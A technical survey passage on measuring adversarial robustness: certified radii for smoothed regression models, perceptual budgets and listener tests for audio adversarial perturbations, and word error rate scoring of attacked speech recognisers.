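On the camera task, this method nearly matched the earlier certified errors without widening the 5-metre region. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues found that images with little or no certified radius tended to have poor lighting, an awkward viewpoint or something blocking the view.

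All these radii are L2 lengths. To cover L-infinity perturbations, the α-smoothing certificate divides the radius by √d, where d is the number of input values. For a colour photograph of 480 by 854 pixels, √d is about 1,100, so an L2 radius of 0.1 becomes an L-infinity radius of 0.00009, about a fortieth of one brightness step.

### A certificate from the variance and the gradient

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, object to centring the region of acceptable outputs on f(x), because the user receives the smoothed prediction. Moving the region to the smoothed prediction would invalidate the α-smoothing proof, because the centre would then be a random estimate. They also object that counting acceptable outputs discards information about how much the outputs vary. Their certificate limits how far the smoothed prediction can move from its clean value.

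| Method | Final prediction | Guarantee for every perturbation of L2 length R or less | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | Median over noisy copies | It stays between two percentiles of the clean input's noisy outputs | Smoothed prediction, if both percentiles are within τ of it |
| RS-Reg, basic version | Output for one noisy copy | It is within τ with probability at least P | y or f(x) |
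| α-smoothing | Trimmed average of n noisy copies | It is within τ with probability at least P | y or f(x) |
| Zhang and Frank | Average over the noise, g(x) | It moves by at most τ | Smoothed prediction g(x) |

Their simplest version needs only C, the variance of the network's output when one adds noise to the clean input. Moving the input by a distance R makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely. The ratio of new to old probability has a variance of e^(R²/σ²) − 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the shift:

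|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √C · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1)

Setting the right-hand side equal to τ and solving for R gives

R = σ · √ln(1 + τ²/C)

Some function with variance C moves by exactly this much, so a tester can't improve the formula without knowing more about the model.

The extra information that Zhang and Frank use is G, the length of the gradient of the smoothed prediction at the clean input. A straight-line trend with slope G accounts for σ²G² of the variance and moves the output by RG. Only the remaining variance can contribute to a further shift:

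worst shift = √(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + RG

The worst perturbation is in the direction of the gradient. The quantity under the first root is never negative and is zero only if the network is linear.

This equation has no simple solution for R, but the worst shift always grows with R, so the tester can find the answer by bisection. Suppose σ = 0.5, τ = 10, C = 25 and G = 0, and the search starts with the range from 0 to 1. At R = 0.5 the worst shift is 4.2, which is less than τ, so the answer lies above 0.5. At 0.75 the shift is 12.5, so the answer lies below 0.75. The shift is 7.4 at 0.625 and 9.7 at 0.6875. Further halving gives R = 0.696.

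The next table shows how the radius depends on G in this example.

| What the tester knows about G | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Nothing (variance alone) | 0.634 |
| G = 0 | 0.696 |
| G = 6.3 | 0.634 |
| G = 10, the largest value possible when C = 25 | 1.000 |

A steeper gradient doesn't always mean a smaller radius. At G = 10 the network must be linear, so it has no hidden steep sections. The radius is smallest when G is about 6.3, where knowing the gradient doesn't help at all. Zhang and Frank therefore calculate a confidence interval for G and use whichever value in it gives the smallest radius.

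Their strongest version also uses the average output and known limits on the output, such as −180° and 180° for an angle. The worst-case function is then flat wherever it reaches a limit, and a numerical solver has to find this function before each bisection step. On the digit task below, computing a certificate took about 5 to 10 seconds on an A100 GPU, mostly spent running the network on 10,000 noisy copies of the input.

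### Results on digits and faces

Zhang and Frank first tried the formula with C and G on three simple functions of two inputs, whose true worst case they could calculate numerically. The formula's average radii were 1.1 to 2.4 times those of α-smoothing, and no certificate exceeded the true radius.

They then used the strongest version on two image tasks with 100 test images each. One network estimates how far a handwritten digit is rotated, and the other, a pretrained model called MiVOLO-v2, estimates a person's age from a photograph. The table gives the average certified radius for each method at its best noise level.

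| Task and tolerance | Zhang and Frank | The same without the gradient | α-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit rotation, 10 degrees | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.120 |
| Age, 6 years | 2.152 | 1.651 | 0.817 |

A radius of 0.210 covers a change of about two brightness steps (out of 255) in each of the 784 pixels of a digit, or 54 steps in one pixel. For the faces, which have 12,288 colour values, a radius of 2.152 covers about five steps in every value.

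The average for α-smoothing includes zeros for 6 digits and 59 faces, because α-smoothing certified no radius for them. The new method had the larger radius on 94 digits and 76 faces. On the other 24 faces, the α-smoothing radius was larger by an average of only 0.234.

On digits, the new method's advantage comes from heavy noise. At the lightest noise level, σ = 0.06, α-smoothing had an average radius of 0.120, against 0.078 for the new method at a somewhat stricter confidence level. At σ = 0.5 and above, α-smoothing certified nothing, probably because too few noisy predictions fell within 10 degrees of f(x). The new method did best at σ = 0.75, the heaviest noise tried.

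The comparison is also not quite equal, because both methods used a "success probability" of 0.9 but defined it differently. For α-smoothing, it is the chance that the prediction lands in the acceptable region, while for Zhang and Frank, it is the confidence that their estimates of C and G are good enough for the certificate to hold.

### When an attack contradicts a certificate

To measure how conservative the certificates were, Zhang and Frank attacked the smoothed digit model with PGD at σ = 0.5. For each image, they searched for the largest radius at which PGD failed to move the prediction by more than 10 degrees. On 82 images, that radius was 3.4 times the certified one on average. The true limit should lie between the two.

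On the other 18 images, PGD found no failure even at an L2 length of 5, which is enough to change every pixel by 46 brightness steps. Zhang and Frank count these certificates as confirmed. It seems at least as likely that PGD missed existing failures, especially as it maximised the absolute deviation, which gives no useful direction at the clean input.

The attack disproved two of the 100 certificates by moving the prediction more than 10 degrees within the certified radius. Those two radii were 2.6 and 1.5 times too large.

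The theorem can still be correct, because it uses the true values of C and G, while the tester has only estimates from a sample. The confidence intervals for those estimates rely on sampling errors following a bell curve, an approximation that becomes accurate only as the sample grows. Suppose a network outputs 1,000 for one noisy copy in 20,000 and 0 for the rest, so the true variance is about 50. A sample of 10,000 copies has a 61% chance of containing no extreme output. The estimated variance is then zero, the confidence interval has no width, and the formula gives an unlimited radius.

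Zhang and Frank point out that at 95% confidence, up to 5 in 100 certificates would be expected to be wrong, so 2 is within that limit. That comparison is probably too generous, because the certificates usually have a wide safety margin and an attack will expose only those whose estimates are badly wrong.

The attack may also be partly responsible. It estimated the smoothed prediction from only 2,000 copies at each step. It also averaged angles around the circle, so 175° and −175° average to 180°, whereas the certificate treats angles as ordinary numbers and would give 0°. For a digit turned almost upside down, the attack and the certificate may therefore have used different predictions.

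The basic RS-Reg certificate and α-smoothing avoid the bell-curve assumption because they only count acceptable outputs, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for a count is valid at any sample size. The tester still has to choose a high confidence level, and the α-smoothing camera tests used only 75%, with 100 noisy copies per image. Exact intervals for the variance also exist when outputs have known limits, but they are wider and would give smaller radii.

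### Stable predictions can still be wrong

A constant model gets the best possible score on a certified radius around its own prediction, as it does on deviation. For example, a model that predicts an age of 30 for every face has zero variance and zero gradient, so its radius is unlimited. Adding more smoothing noise can also make a real network's predictions more nearly constant, because the noise hides details the network needs to tell inputs apart.

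In the age results, the original network's average error on the test faces was 6.73 years, already more than the 6-year tolerance. The radius of 2.152 came from the heaviest noise tried, and Zhang and Frank report that heavier noise made the smoothed predictions less accurate. The radius may be large partly because the smoothed predictions depend less on the face.

For digit rotation, they use three measures that take accuracy into account:

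- Absolute certified accuracy at R: the share of all test inputs with a clean error of at most 10 degrees and a certified radius of at least R.
- Conditional certified accuracy at R: among inputs with a certified radius of at least R, the share with a clean error of at most 10 degrees.
- Certified mean error at R: the average clean error among inputs with a certified radius of at least R.

If the digits were rotated at random, a model that always predicted 0° would have an absolute certified accuracy of 5.6% at every radius and a certified mean error of 90°.

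| Radius R | Absolute certified accuracy, Zhang and Frank | α-smoothing | Certified mean error, Zhang and Frank | α-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 80% | 4.36° | 3.56° |
| 0.15 | 95% | 39% | 3.90° | 4.65° |
| 0.20 | 54% | 7% | 4.09° | 5.33° |
| 0.25 | 5% | 0% | 1.94° | 5.65° |

Absolute certified accuracy is the best of the three for comparing models, because it counts every test input. The other two leave out inputs without a large enough radius, so a method can score well on them by certifying only a few easy cases. The 1.94° in the last row, for example, comes from about five images.

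The camera studies use a certified error instead. For each image and attack size r, it is

error on the attacked image + K, where K applies only if r exceeds the certified radius

Miri Rekavandi and colleagues report the median over all images, with K set to 1.5 metres. The prediction for an image without a certificate could be wrong by any amount, so this is a mild penalty when the tolerance is 5 metres, as it was in two of their three scenes. The first term comes from the attacks they tried, so it isn't a proved limit either. A median can also look good when almost half the images have no certificate.

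Certified accuracy as Zhang and Frank define it also promises less than it may seem to. An input can have a clean error of 10 degrees and a certificate that allows another 10, so a "certified correct" prediction could be 20 degrees off under attack. To prove that the attacked error stays within τ, the tester has to subtract the clean error first:

allowed shift = τ − |g(x) − y|

In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, τ = 10 and C = 25, a clean error of 4 leaves an allowed shift of 6, which reduces the variance-only radius from 0.634 to 0.472. If the clean error is more than 10, the input gets no certificate. The share of test inputs whose reduced radius is at least the attack budget is a lower bound on robust accuracy under an L2 attack, subject to the confidence level of the estimates. The tester can report this bound next to the upper bound found by PGD on the same smoothed model.

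## Measuring how large and how audible a change to speech is

The regression tests measured the size of perturbations with vector norms. Testers also use norms for speech because an attack can apply them at every step, but norms poorly reflect what people hear. Setting a perturbation budget for speech therefore requires a physical measure of size, an estimate of audibility and, in the end, tests with human listeners.

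### Signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the L2 length of the recording x with that of the perturbation δ, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ )

A higher SNR means a smaller perturbation. To enforce a minimum SNR, the tester sets the L2 budget to ε = ‖x‖₂ / 10^(SNR/20).

| SNR | Length of δ relative to x | Energy of δ relative to x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 100% | 100% |
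| 20 dB | 10% | 1% |
| 30 dB | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 40 dB | 1% | 0.01% |

As rough guides, Olivier and Raj treat 20 dB as noise that doesn't disturb comprehension and 30 to 40 dB as imperceptible.

Published formulas and descriptions need checking. Olivier and Raj print the factor of 20 inside the logarithm, which would turn 20 dB into 2.3, although their conversion to ε is correct. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) describes its limit on the perturbation as a maximum SNR, but a limit on noise is a minimum SNR. Its abstract also states that the attacks based on human hearing improved the SNR, but the SNR fell in the paper's results.

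### A limit on every sample

An L-infinity budget caps the change to each sample of the waveform. The same cap allows more noise relative to the speech in a quiet recording than in a loud one. Suppose samples run from −1 to 1 and the cap, ε, is 0.002. If the recording has a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can't fall below 34 dB. At an RMS level of 0.01, it can fall to 14 dB.

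*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scaling the cap to each recording. It requires an SNR of at least 27 dB and enforces this by letting each sample change by at most 4.5% of the recording's RMS level. This is stricter than requiring 27 dB alone, which would let an attacker concentrate the whole change in one sample. In a ten-second recording, which has 160,000 samples at the usual rate, that sample could change by about 18 times the RMS level, and listeners would hear a click.

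The cap doesn't keep noise out of the pauses. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) note that attacks with this kind of limit add a little noise consistently throughout the recording.

### Noise in the pauses

Overall SNR adds up energy over the whole recording, so it doesn't show where the noise falls. Segmental SNR divides the recording into short frames, calculates an SNR for each and averages them:

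segmental SNR = average over frames of 10 · log₁₀( energy of x in the frame / energy of δ in the frame )

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, use frames of 16 milliseconds, or 256 samples.

Suppose a recording contains one second of speech with an RMS level of 0.1, followed by a one-second pause with background noise at 0.001. All three perturbations below have the same overall SNR.

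| Perturbation | RMS level in speech | RMS level in pause | Overall SNR | Segmental SNR | Lowest frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that follows the loudness of the recording | 0.0141 | 0.00014 | 17 dB | 17 dB | 17 dB |
| Steady hiss | 0.01 | 0.01 | 17 dB | 0 dB | −20 dB |
| Loud noise in the pause, almost none in the speech | 0.00014 | 0.0141 | 17 dB | 17 dB | −23 dB |

Segmental SNR reveals the steady hiss because the pause counts as much as the speech. But it gives the third perturbation the same score as the first. Averaging the logarithms is equivalent to subtracting the average noise level in decibels from the average speech level, so rearranging the noise levels among frames doesn't change the score. A tester should therefore report the lowest frame values as well as the average. If the original contains digital silence, the ratio there is zero and its logarithm is undefined,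 so the tester also has to limit each frame's value to a fixed range.

Segmental SNR is also hard to compare across kinds of audio. Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked an ordinary recogniser and measured 23.3 dB for music but 11.8 dB for birdsong. They found that the absolute amount of added noise was similar, and the clips sounded similarly distorted. They attribute the higher score for music to its wider range of loudness.

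Both versions of SNR measure energy, whether or not anyone can hear it. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, note that when an attack hides its noise under louder sounds, the audible part is smaller than segmental SNR indicates. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 listeners consistently gave audio with adversarial perturbations better quality ratings than audio with white noise of equal energy, especially at higher noise levels.

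### Masking thresholds

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, which is called frequency masking. It also hides sounds of similar frequency for up to a few hundred milliseconds afterwards and, more weakly, just before it starts (temporal masking). MP3 compression uses these effects to discard sounds that people wouldn't hear. Qin and colleagues used frequency masking to decide where an attack could put its noise. Their method works as follows:

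1. **Short-time spectrum.** The method cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, one starting every 512 samples. It calculates the power at each frequency in decibels, on a scale that sets the strongest component to 96 dB.
2. **Maskers.** It looks for peaks in each spectrum that are loud enough to hear in a quiet room. A peak counts as a masker if it is the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands that reflect how the ear separates frequencies.
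3. **Threshold for each masker.** It estimates how loud another sound can be before the masker stops hiding it. By their formula, a 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz hides sounds of up to about 62 dB at its own frequency. One Bark higher, near 1,165 Hz, the limit is 46 dB, and one Bark lower, near 850 Hz, it is 35 dB.
4. **Combined threshold.** It adds up the energies of these individual thresholds and of the threshold of hearing in quiet. The result, θ(k), is the masking threshold at frequency k in that window.
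5. **Penalty.** It measures the perturbation's power p(k) on the same scale and penalises only the part above the threshold:

penalty = average over frequencies of max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 )

A component 5 dB above the threshold adds 5 to the sum used to compute this average, while one 20 dB below it adds nothing. The attack can therefore add a lot of energy where loud speech masks it without raising the average.

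The attack runs in two stages, because Qin and colleagues found it hard to push a large perturbation under the threshold directly. The first stage looks for a small perturbation that produces the attacker's chosen transcript, tightening an L-infinity limit by at least 20% after each success. The second stage removes that limit and minimises the recogniser's loss plus α times the penalty. It regularly checks whether the attack still works, raising α by 20% if it does and lowering it by 20% if it doesn't. On 1,000 recordings, the attack produced the exact target sentence every time.

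A penalty reduces audible noise but does not rule it out, so parts of the final perturbation can exceed the threshold. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, made the threshold a hard limit. After each step, their PGD attack on software that removes background noise reduces any component above the threshold to the threshold. They also included temporal masking and lowered all thresholds by 12 dB, because listeners had detected perturbations made with the earlier method.

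*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) instead raises the masking threshold by up to 40 dB and adds an L2 budget. Describing the noise only as "masked" therefore omits the most important number, the offset from the calculated threshold.

The threshold also depends on an assumed playback volume, because an audio file doesn't determine how loudly someone will play it. Qin and colleagues set the loudest component to 96 dB, while Schwarzer and colleagues convert sample values to sound levels directly. A listener who turns up the volume may hear noise that is below the threshold in either calculation.

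Noise with a lower SNR can be harder to hear if the speech masks it. Ettenhofer and colleagues compared an attack that limits the L2 length of the noise with one that uses a masking penalty. The average SNR was 22.74 dB with the L2 limit and 7.06 dB with the masking penalty, so the masked noise had about 37 times as much energy relative to the speech. Listeners still found the masked noise harder to detect.

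### Automatic quality scores

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) compares a degraded recording with the original and predicts how listeners would rate its quality. It is an international telecommunications standard, designed mainly for telephone networks and speech compression. DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts how listeners would rate speech cleaned by noise-suppression software, and it doesn't need the original. Neither predicts whether a person could tell two recordings apart or would write down the same words for both. STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) is more relevant to whether the written words would match, because it estimates how understandable the speech is.

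PESQ's reliability depends on the kind of distortion. *A Single-Processor Approach to Speech Processing Pipeline of Bilateral Cochlear Implants* (2014) cites an analysis that found PESQ among the most reliable predictors of perceived quality. *Dual-Stage Low-Complexity Reconfigurable Speech Enhancement* (2021) says PESQ doesn't correlate well with listeners' ratings in background noise. An adversarial perturbation is usually more like added noise than like a poor telephone line, so the second finding is a reason for caution when using PESQ to measure perturbations.

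Schwarzer and colleagues found that DNSMOS, the similar network NISQA, and Whisper's word error rate all worked reasonably well for measuring a finished attack but poorly as attack objectives, because optimising them made the denoiser output noise that fooled the scoring network. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) attacks a quality model itself and shifts its ratings of the speech, the background and the whole recording. If an attack has optimised a score, the tester needs a different score to judge the result.

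Automatic scores can still match listeners' judgements of which attack sounds better. In *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), a method for hiding private speech from recognisers beat three competitors on an automatic score and in ratings by 49 listeners, where it led by 1.35 to 1.75 points. This comparison doesn't show whether listeners can hear the method's changes to the speech.

### What listeners heard

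Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and gave each person one of three tasks. They compared their masked attack with an earlier one by Carlini and Wagner (2018), which limits how much each sample can change.

| Task | Unmodified speech | Earlier attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Called a clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |
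| Picked out the original from a pair (chance is 50%) | – | 82% | 66% |

On single clips, the difference between masked and unmodified speech was not statistically significant. But listeners who could compare the two versions did better than chance. Qin and colleagues also made a version designed to survive playback in a room, and 83% of listeners heard noise in it.

In 2023, Ettenhofer et al. asked 25 colleagues and friends similar questions, using their own implementation of masking. Their L2 attack is adapted from Carlini and Wagner's.

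| Task | Original | L2 attack | Masked attack | Masked attack built for rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated a single clip clean | 82% | 14% | 36% | 6% |
| Called a clip identical to the original | 90% | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| Picked out the original from a pair | – | 80% | 80% | 86% |

Masking made the attack harder to hear, but "imperceptible" was an overstatement. Listeners rated the masked clips as clean less than half as often as the originals, and they picked out the original just as often against the masked attack as against the L2 attack. For the masked attack, the last two rows are consistent: if listeners heard no difference in 44% of pairs and guessed, and chose correctly in the rest, they would be right about 78% of the time. For the L2 attack, they always heard a difference but chose the wrong clip in a fifth of pairs, so they could notice a change without knowing which clip had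 been altered.

The two studies attacked different recognisers with different masking software, which may explain much of the gap between their results. The online player that Ettenhofer and colleagues used also displayed a small picture of each waveform, which could have revealed some manipulations. The other clips in a session affect listeners' judgements too. In the study by Qin and colleagues, listeners heard noise in 19% of unmodified clips in one round but only 6% in another, which included some obviously noisy clips. A figure for attacked clips is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for unmodified clips from the same session.

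Ettenhofer and colleagues also asked each participant to transcribe one clip, either an original or one of four attacked versions, and to note any words in the background. Everyone transcribed the speech correctly, but three people also heard extra words. Two of them heard the masked attack built for rooms and couldn't identify the words correctly. The third heard the L2 attack and picked out "please" from the target phrase.

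This check matters because adversarial testing assumes that the correct transcript stays the same. But 25 people divided among five versions is only about five per version. Even if all five transcribe a version correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

In 2025, Schwarzer and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison, an ABX test with 15 audio and multimedia researchers. In this test, the listener hears clips A and B and then decides which of them matches a third clip, X. The average score over 12 pairs of five-second clips was 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Listeners would score roughly 59% if they heard the difference in 18% of trials and guessed in the rest.

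The result was not significantly above chance, but with so few people and clips, the true score could be well above 59%. Scores varied a lot between participants and between clips. In a separate task, the listeners could transcribe the attacked recordings reasonably well, but hardly any of the denoisers' output. The listeners heard attacks made under a tighter masking limit than the 12 dB offset of the main experiments, so the result doesn't show that 12 dB is enough to hide the noise. It also doesn't show that noise as quiet as the listeners heard would defeat a speech recogniser.

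When the added sound is itself speech, whether people notice it is a separate question from whether they understand it. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) played videos to 16 people, with a misleading voice added at different volumes. The attacks targeted a model that answers questions about videos.

| Volume of added voice | Ratings that noticed it | Ratings that understood every word | Attack success |
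|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

The measured success rate was already 18.3% with the voice muted, so the quietest voice added less than four percentage points. At the middle volume, listeners noticed the voice in most ratings but understood all of it in very few, so asking only one of the two questions would have been misleading.

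*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) separates these questions by telling listeners more at each stage. It asked 25 listeners per clip whether they heard anything abnormal, then told them the clip contained a voice and asked what words they heard, and finally gave them eight phrases to choose from. For five of the six clips, only one or two people chose the right phrase. The question about abnormality has to come first because listeners can't answer it naturally once they know about the voice.

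Quality ratings work well for ranking attacks. Eisenhofer and colleagues had 355 people rate clips from 0 to 100 in a MUSHRA test, a standard format that hides the untouched original and a deliberately degraded version among the other clips. However, their main statistical test was for any difference in ratings among all six clips, and the degraded clip could produce one by itself. To show that an attack is audible, the tester has to compare its ratings directly with those of the hidden original.

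### When the recordings no longer line up

SNR, sample limits and masking penalties are all designed for perturbations added on top of existing speech. If the attacker instead places a sound before the speech, the original has no signal there, so segmental SNR is undefined for those frames and almost nothing masks the sound. Overall SNR then depends mostly on the length of the speech. A one-second sound as loud as the speech gives an SNR of 10 dB before ten seconds of speech and 20 dB before a hundred seconds.

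Listeners then have to judge whether the sound seems suspicious. *GhostPrefix* (2026) supplements SNR with such a listening test. It mixed its attack sounds with ordinary ones, such as traffic, alarms and door knocks, and played them to 20 people who didn't know that any were adversarial.

Resynthesised speech, in which software generates a whole new recording, causes the opposite problem because the measured change can be huge when the audible one is tiny. Schwarzer and colleagues note that delaying speech by a few milliseconds produces a very large waveform error with almost no loss of intelligibility. For example, delaying a steady 200 Hz tone by 2.5 milliseconds turns every peak into a trough. The difference between the two waveforms is then twice as large as the tone, which gives an SNR of −6 dB, yet the tone sounds the same. Sample limits and masking thresholds also fail because both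 start from that difference. PESQ handles delays better because it aligns the recordings first, but listeners still need to confirm that the words are the same.

### Choosing a budget

For a perturbation added on top of speech, a tester can choose the budget in five steps:

1. **Set physical limits to try.** Minimum SNRs of 20, 30 and 40 dB are a reasonable start, combined with a cap on each sample scaled to the recording's RMS level. The report should give the formulas, the average segmental SNR and the lowest frames.
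2. **Add a perceptual limit.** A reasonable start is to lower the masking threshold by 16 dB, the strictest offset that Schwarzer and colleagues report. The tester should state the offset and the assumed playback level, check how much of the finished perturbation exceeds the threshold, and add a quality score that the attack didn't optimise.
3. **Have listeners compare.** They should hear the strongest attack at each limit, mixed with pairs in which both clips are the original. The tester fixes the pass mark beforehand, for instance that listeners call attacked pairs identical at most five percentage points less often than pairs that really are identical.
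4. **Have other listeners transcribe.** These people should not have heard the originals or the target phrase. Some should transcribe unmodified clips, to show how many mistakes people make anyway. If 60 independent transcripts of attacked clips contain no extra errors, the true rate of such errors is probably below 5%.
5. **Keep the largest budget that passes both checks.** If the attacker doesn't need to stay hidden, the transcription check alone can decide. The tester should repeat the listening checks for each new kind of attack, because two attacks with the same SNR can sound very different.

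## Scoring the transcript of an attacked recording

An attack within the chosen budget may change one word of the transcript or all of them. The standard score, the word error rate (WER), counts the wrong words and weights them equally, regardless of how much each one changes the meaning.

### Counting the errors

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. To count the errors, software first aligns the two texts by matching words in the transcript to words in the reference. It looks for the alignment with the fewest errors by filling in a grid. Each cell holds the smallest number of errors between the first few words of one text and the first few of the other, which the software calculates from three neighbouring cells.

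Two alignments of a transcript with its reference can tie, meaning they have the same number of errors. In *asr_eval*, Sedukhin and Kostin (2026) give the example of a reference that reads "multivariate though" and a transcript that reads "multivariant". The single word could be a wrong version of either reference word, and both alignments give one substitution and one deletion. Ties don't affect the WER, but they can affect a claim about which words an attack changed. To break a tie, their software chooses the alignment with more exact matches, then the one with fewer differing characters.

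Suppose a speaker says "turn off the kitchen light" and an attacker wants the transcript to read "turn on the kitchen light".

| Transcript | Errors against what was said | WER against what was said | WER against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the kitchen light | None | 0% | 20% |
| Turn on the kitchen light | 1 substitution | 20% | 0% |
| Turn off a kitchen lights | 2 substitutions | 40% | 60% |
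| (empty) | 5 deletions | 100% | 100% |
| Thank you thank you thank you thank you | 5 substitutions, 3 insertions | 160% | 160% |

The second transcript reverses the meaning. The third is harmless but has twice the WER.

The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters and is the usual score for Chinese, which doesn't separate words with spaces. For speech that mixes Chinese and English, *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts each Chinese character and each English word as one unit. Counting characters doesn't solve the problem in the table. With spaces included, "turn on" has 2 errors in 26 characters (8%) and "a kitchen lights" has 4 (15%).

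Before aligning the texts, the software normalises both, for example by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation. Without this step, the perfect transcript "Turn off the kitchen light." would have a WER of 40% against a lower-case, unpunctuated reference, because "Turn" and "light." wouldn't match. Normalisation can also treat "4th" and "fourth" as equal, but Sedukhin and Kostin note that it usually can't handle repeated phrases or unclear word endings. Their reference transcripts can list several accepted versions of a phrase, with a wildcard for unintelligible speech. The wildcard is risky in an adversarial test because it also accepts any words the attack adds there.

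### Three scores for two kinds of attack

Papers on attacks use three scores, and two of them go by the name WER:

- **WER against what was said.** A high value means that an untargeted attack worked.
- **WER against the attacker's sentence.** A low value means that a targeted attack worked.
- **Exact-match rate.** For a targeted attack, this is the share of recordings whose transcript is exactly the attacker's sentence.

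Testing a defence against targeted attacks requires measuring WER against both the attacker's sentence and what was said. In *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021) show a recording of "five seven" that an attack turned into "eight six five". After their defence filtered the sound, the transcript was "five five". The attack missed its target, with a WER of 67% against the attacker's sentence, but half the digits were still wrong, a WER of 50% against what was said.

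The exact-match rate counts a partly successful attack as a failure. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, attacked one recogniser with 300 recordings and got the exact target sentence from 74% of them. The average WER against the target was 14.89%. If the target sentences were of similar length, the failed attempts had an average WER of about 57%, so many of their transcripts probably contained part of the target sentence.

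Each score also needs a baseline from the unmodified recordings. In the kitchen example, an attack that does nothing scores 20% against the attacker's sentence, because that sentence is so similar to the original. For unrelated sentences the baseline is close to 100%. The baseline also matters for exact matches when the attack is untargeted. The recognisers that Pizzi and colleagues tested transcribed 65% to 87% of clean recordings without error, so if a tester counted every imperfect transcript as a success, an attack that did nothing would succeed on 13% to 35% of recordings.

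### Capping and averaging

WER can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of words. A tester can cap each recording's score at 100%, which lowers the average of the four wrong transcripts in the table from 80% to 65%. The cap stops one transcript with many inserted words from dominating the average, but it also gives the same score to an attack that makes the recogniser output nothing and one that makes it output invented text.

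Sedukhin and Kostin use a milder limit, counting any run of more than four inserted words as four. If a recogniser transcribed the kitchen command as "thank you" repeated a hundred times, the ordinary WER would be 4,000%, and theirs would be 180% if the insertions formed a single run. They argue that a hundred repetitions of a word harm understanding much less than a hundred separate errors. They concede that long invented passages that don't repeat are more harmful, and their limit reduces the penalty for those too.

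A tester can combine the scores of several recordings by pooling all their words or by averaging the score of each recording. Suppose the "thank you" transcript in the table, with 8 errors against 5 words, is tested together with a 95-word message that has 2 errors. Pooling gives 10 errors in 100 words, or 10%, while averaging the two scores gives 81%. Pooling suits long dictation, where each word matters about equally, while averaging by recording suits short commands, where each recording is a separate request. A tester who pools can still apply a cap, but has to apply it to each recording's errors before adding them up.

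Neither average shows how the errors are distributed. For five-word commands, the average WER is 20% if every transcript has one wrong word. It is also 20% if seven transcripts out of eight are perfect and the eighth is "thank you" repeated four times. The median is 20% in the first case and zero in the second. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) found a similar pattern in real data. The mean CER tripled between versions of Whisper while the median barely changed, because for a few percent of clips the model produced text more than twice as long as the phrase spoken.

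A tester should report the median word error rate (WER) as well as the mean, along with the share of recordings whose WER exceeds each of several thresholds, much like the tolerance curves for regression. The tester should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole recordings, as in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026), which recalculates each score on 1,000 random resamples of the clips.

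### Invented and looping text

"Thank you" is a realistic example. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people listen to 3,611 recordings from company earnings calls and mark text from seven recognisers that matched nothing in the audio. All seven recognisers invented "thank you" at least once. The researchers had selected recordings on which the recognisers disagreed, so the rates of 21% to 44% don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

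WER is a poor guide to invented text. Barański and colleagues found invented text in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%. The recogniser Canary-1B-Flash had a WER of 110.5%, although only 3.1% of its transcripts contained loops (a word or phrase repeated over and over). It invented text about as often as the related Canary-1B, whose WER was 48.5%, so a few very long loops probably explain much of the difference in WER.

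How often a recogniser gets stuck in a loop, repeating the same text, depends heavily on its design. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) blanked out 30% of the audio in a set of recordings and counted the inserted words. Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops, while a recogniser built on the language model Qwen3 inserted only 1,353, with 3% in loops. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), 8 of the 12 very-high-WER transcripts inspected repeated a single passage between 46 and 3,924 times.

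Decoder settings can also create or suppress loops. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) first measured a CER of 103.57% for Whisper-small on speech affected by a motor disorder, with the decoder allowed up to 200 tokens for clips that averaged 2.4 seconds. Blocking repeated phrases, searching more candidate transcripts and tying the length limit to the clip's duration cut the CER by 26 points. The same changes cut it by less than 5 points for versions of the model trained on such speech. An attack on a recogniser with loose settings can therefore look far more damaging than the same attack on the deployed product, so a test should use the product's settings and report them.

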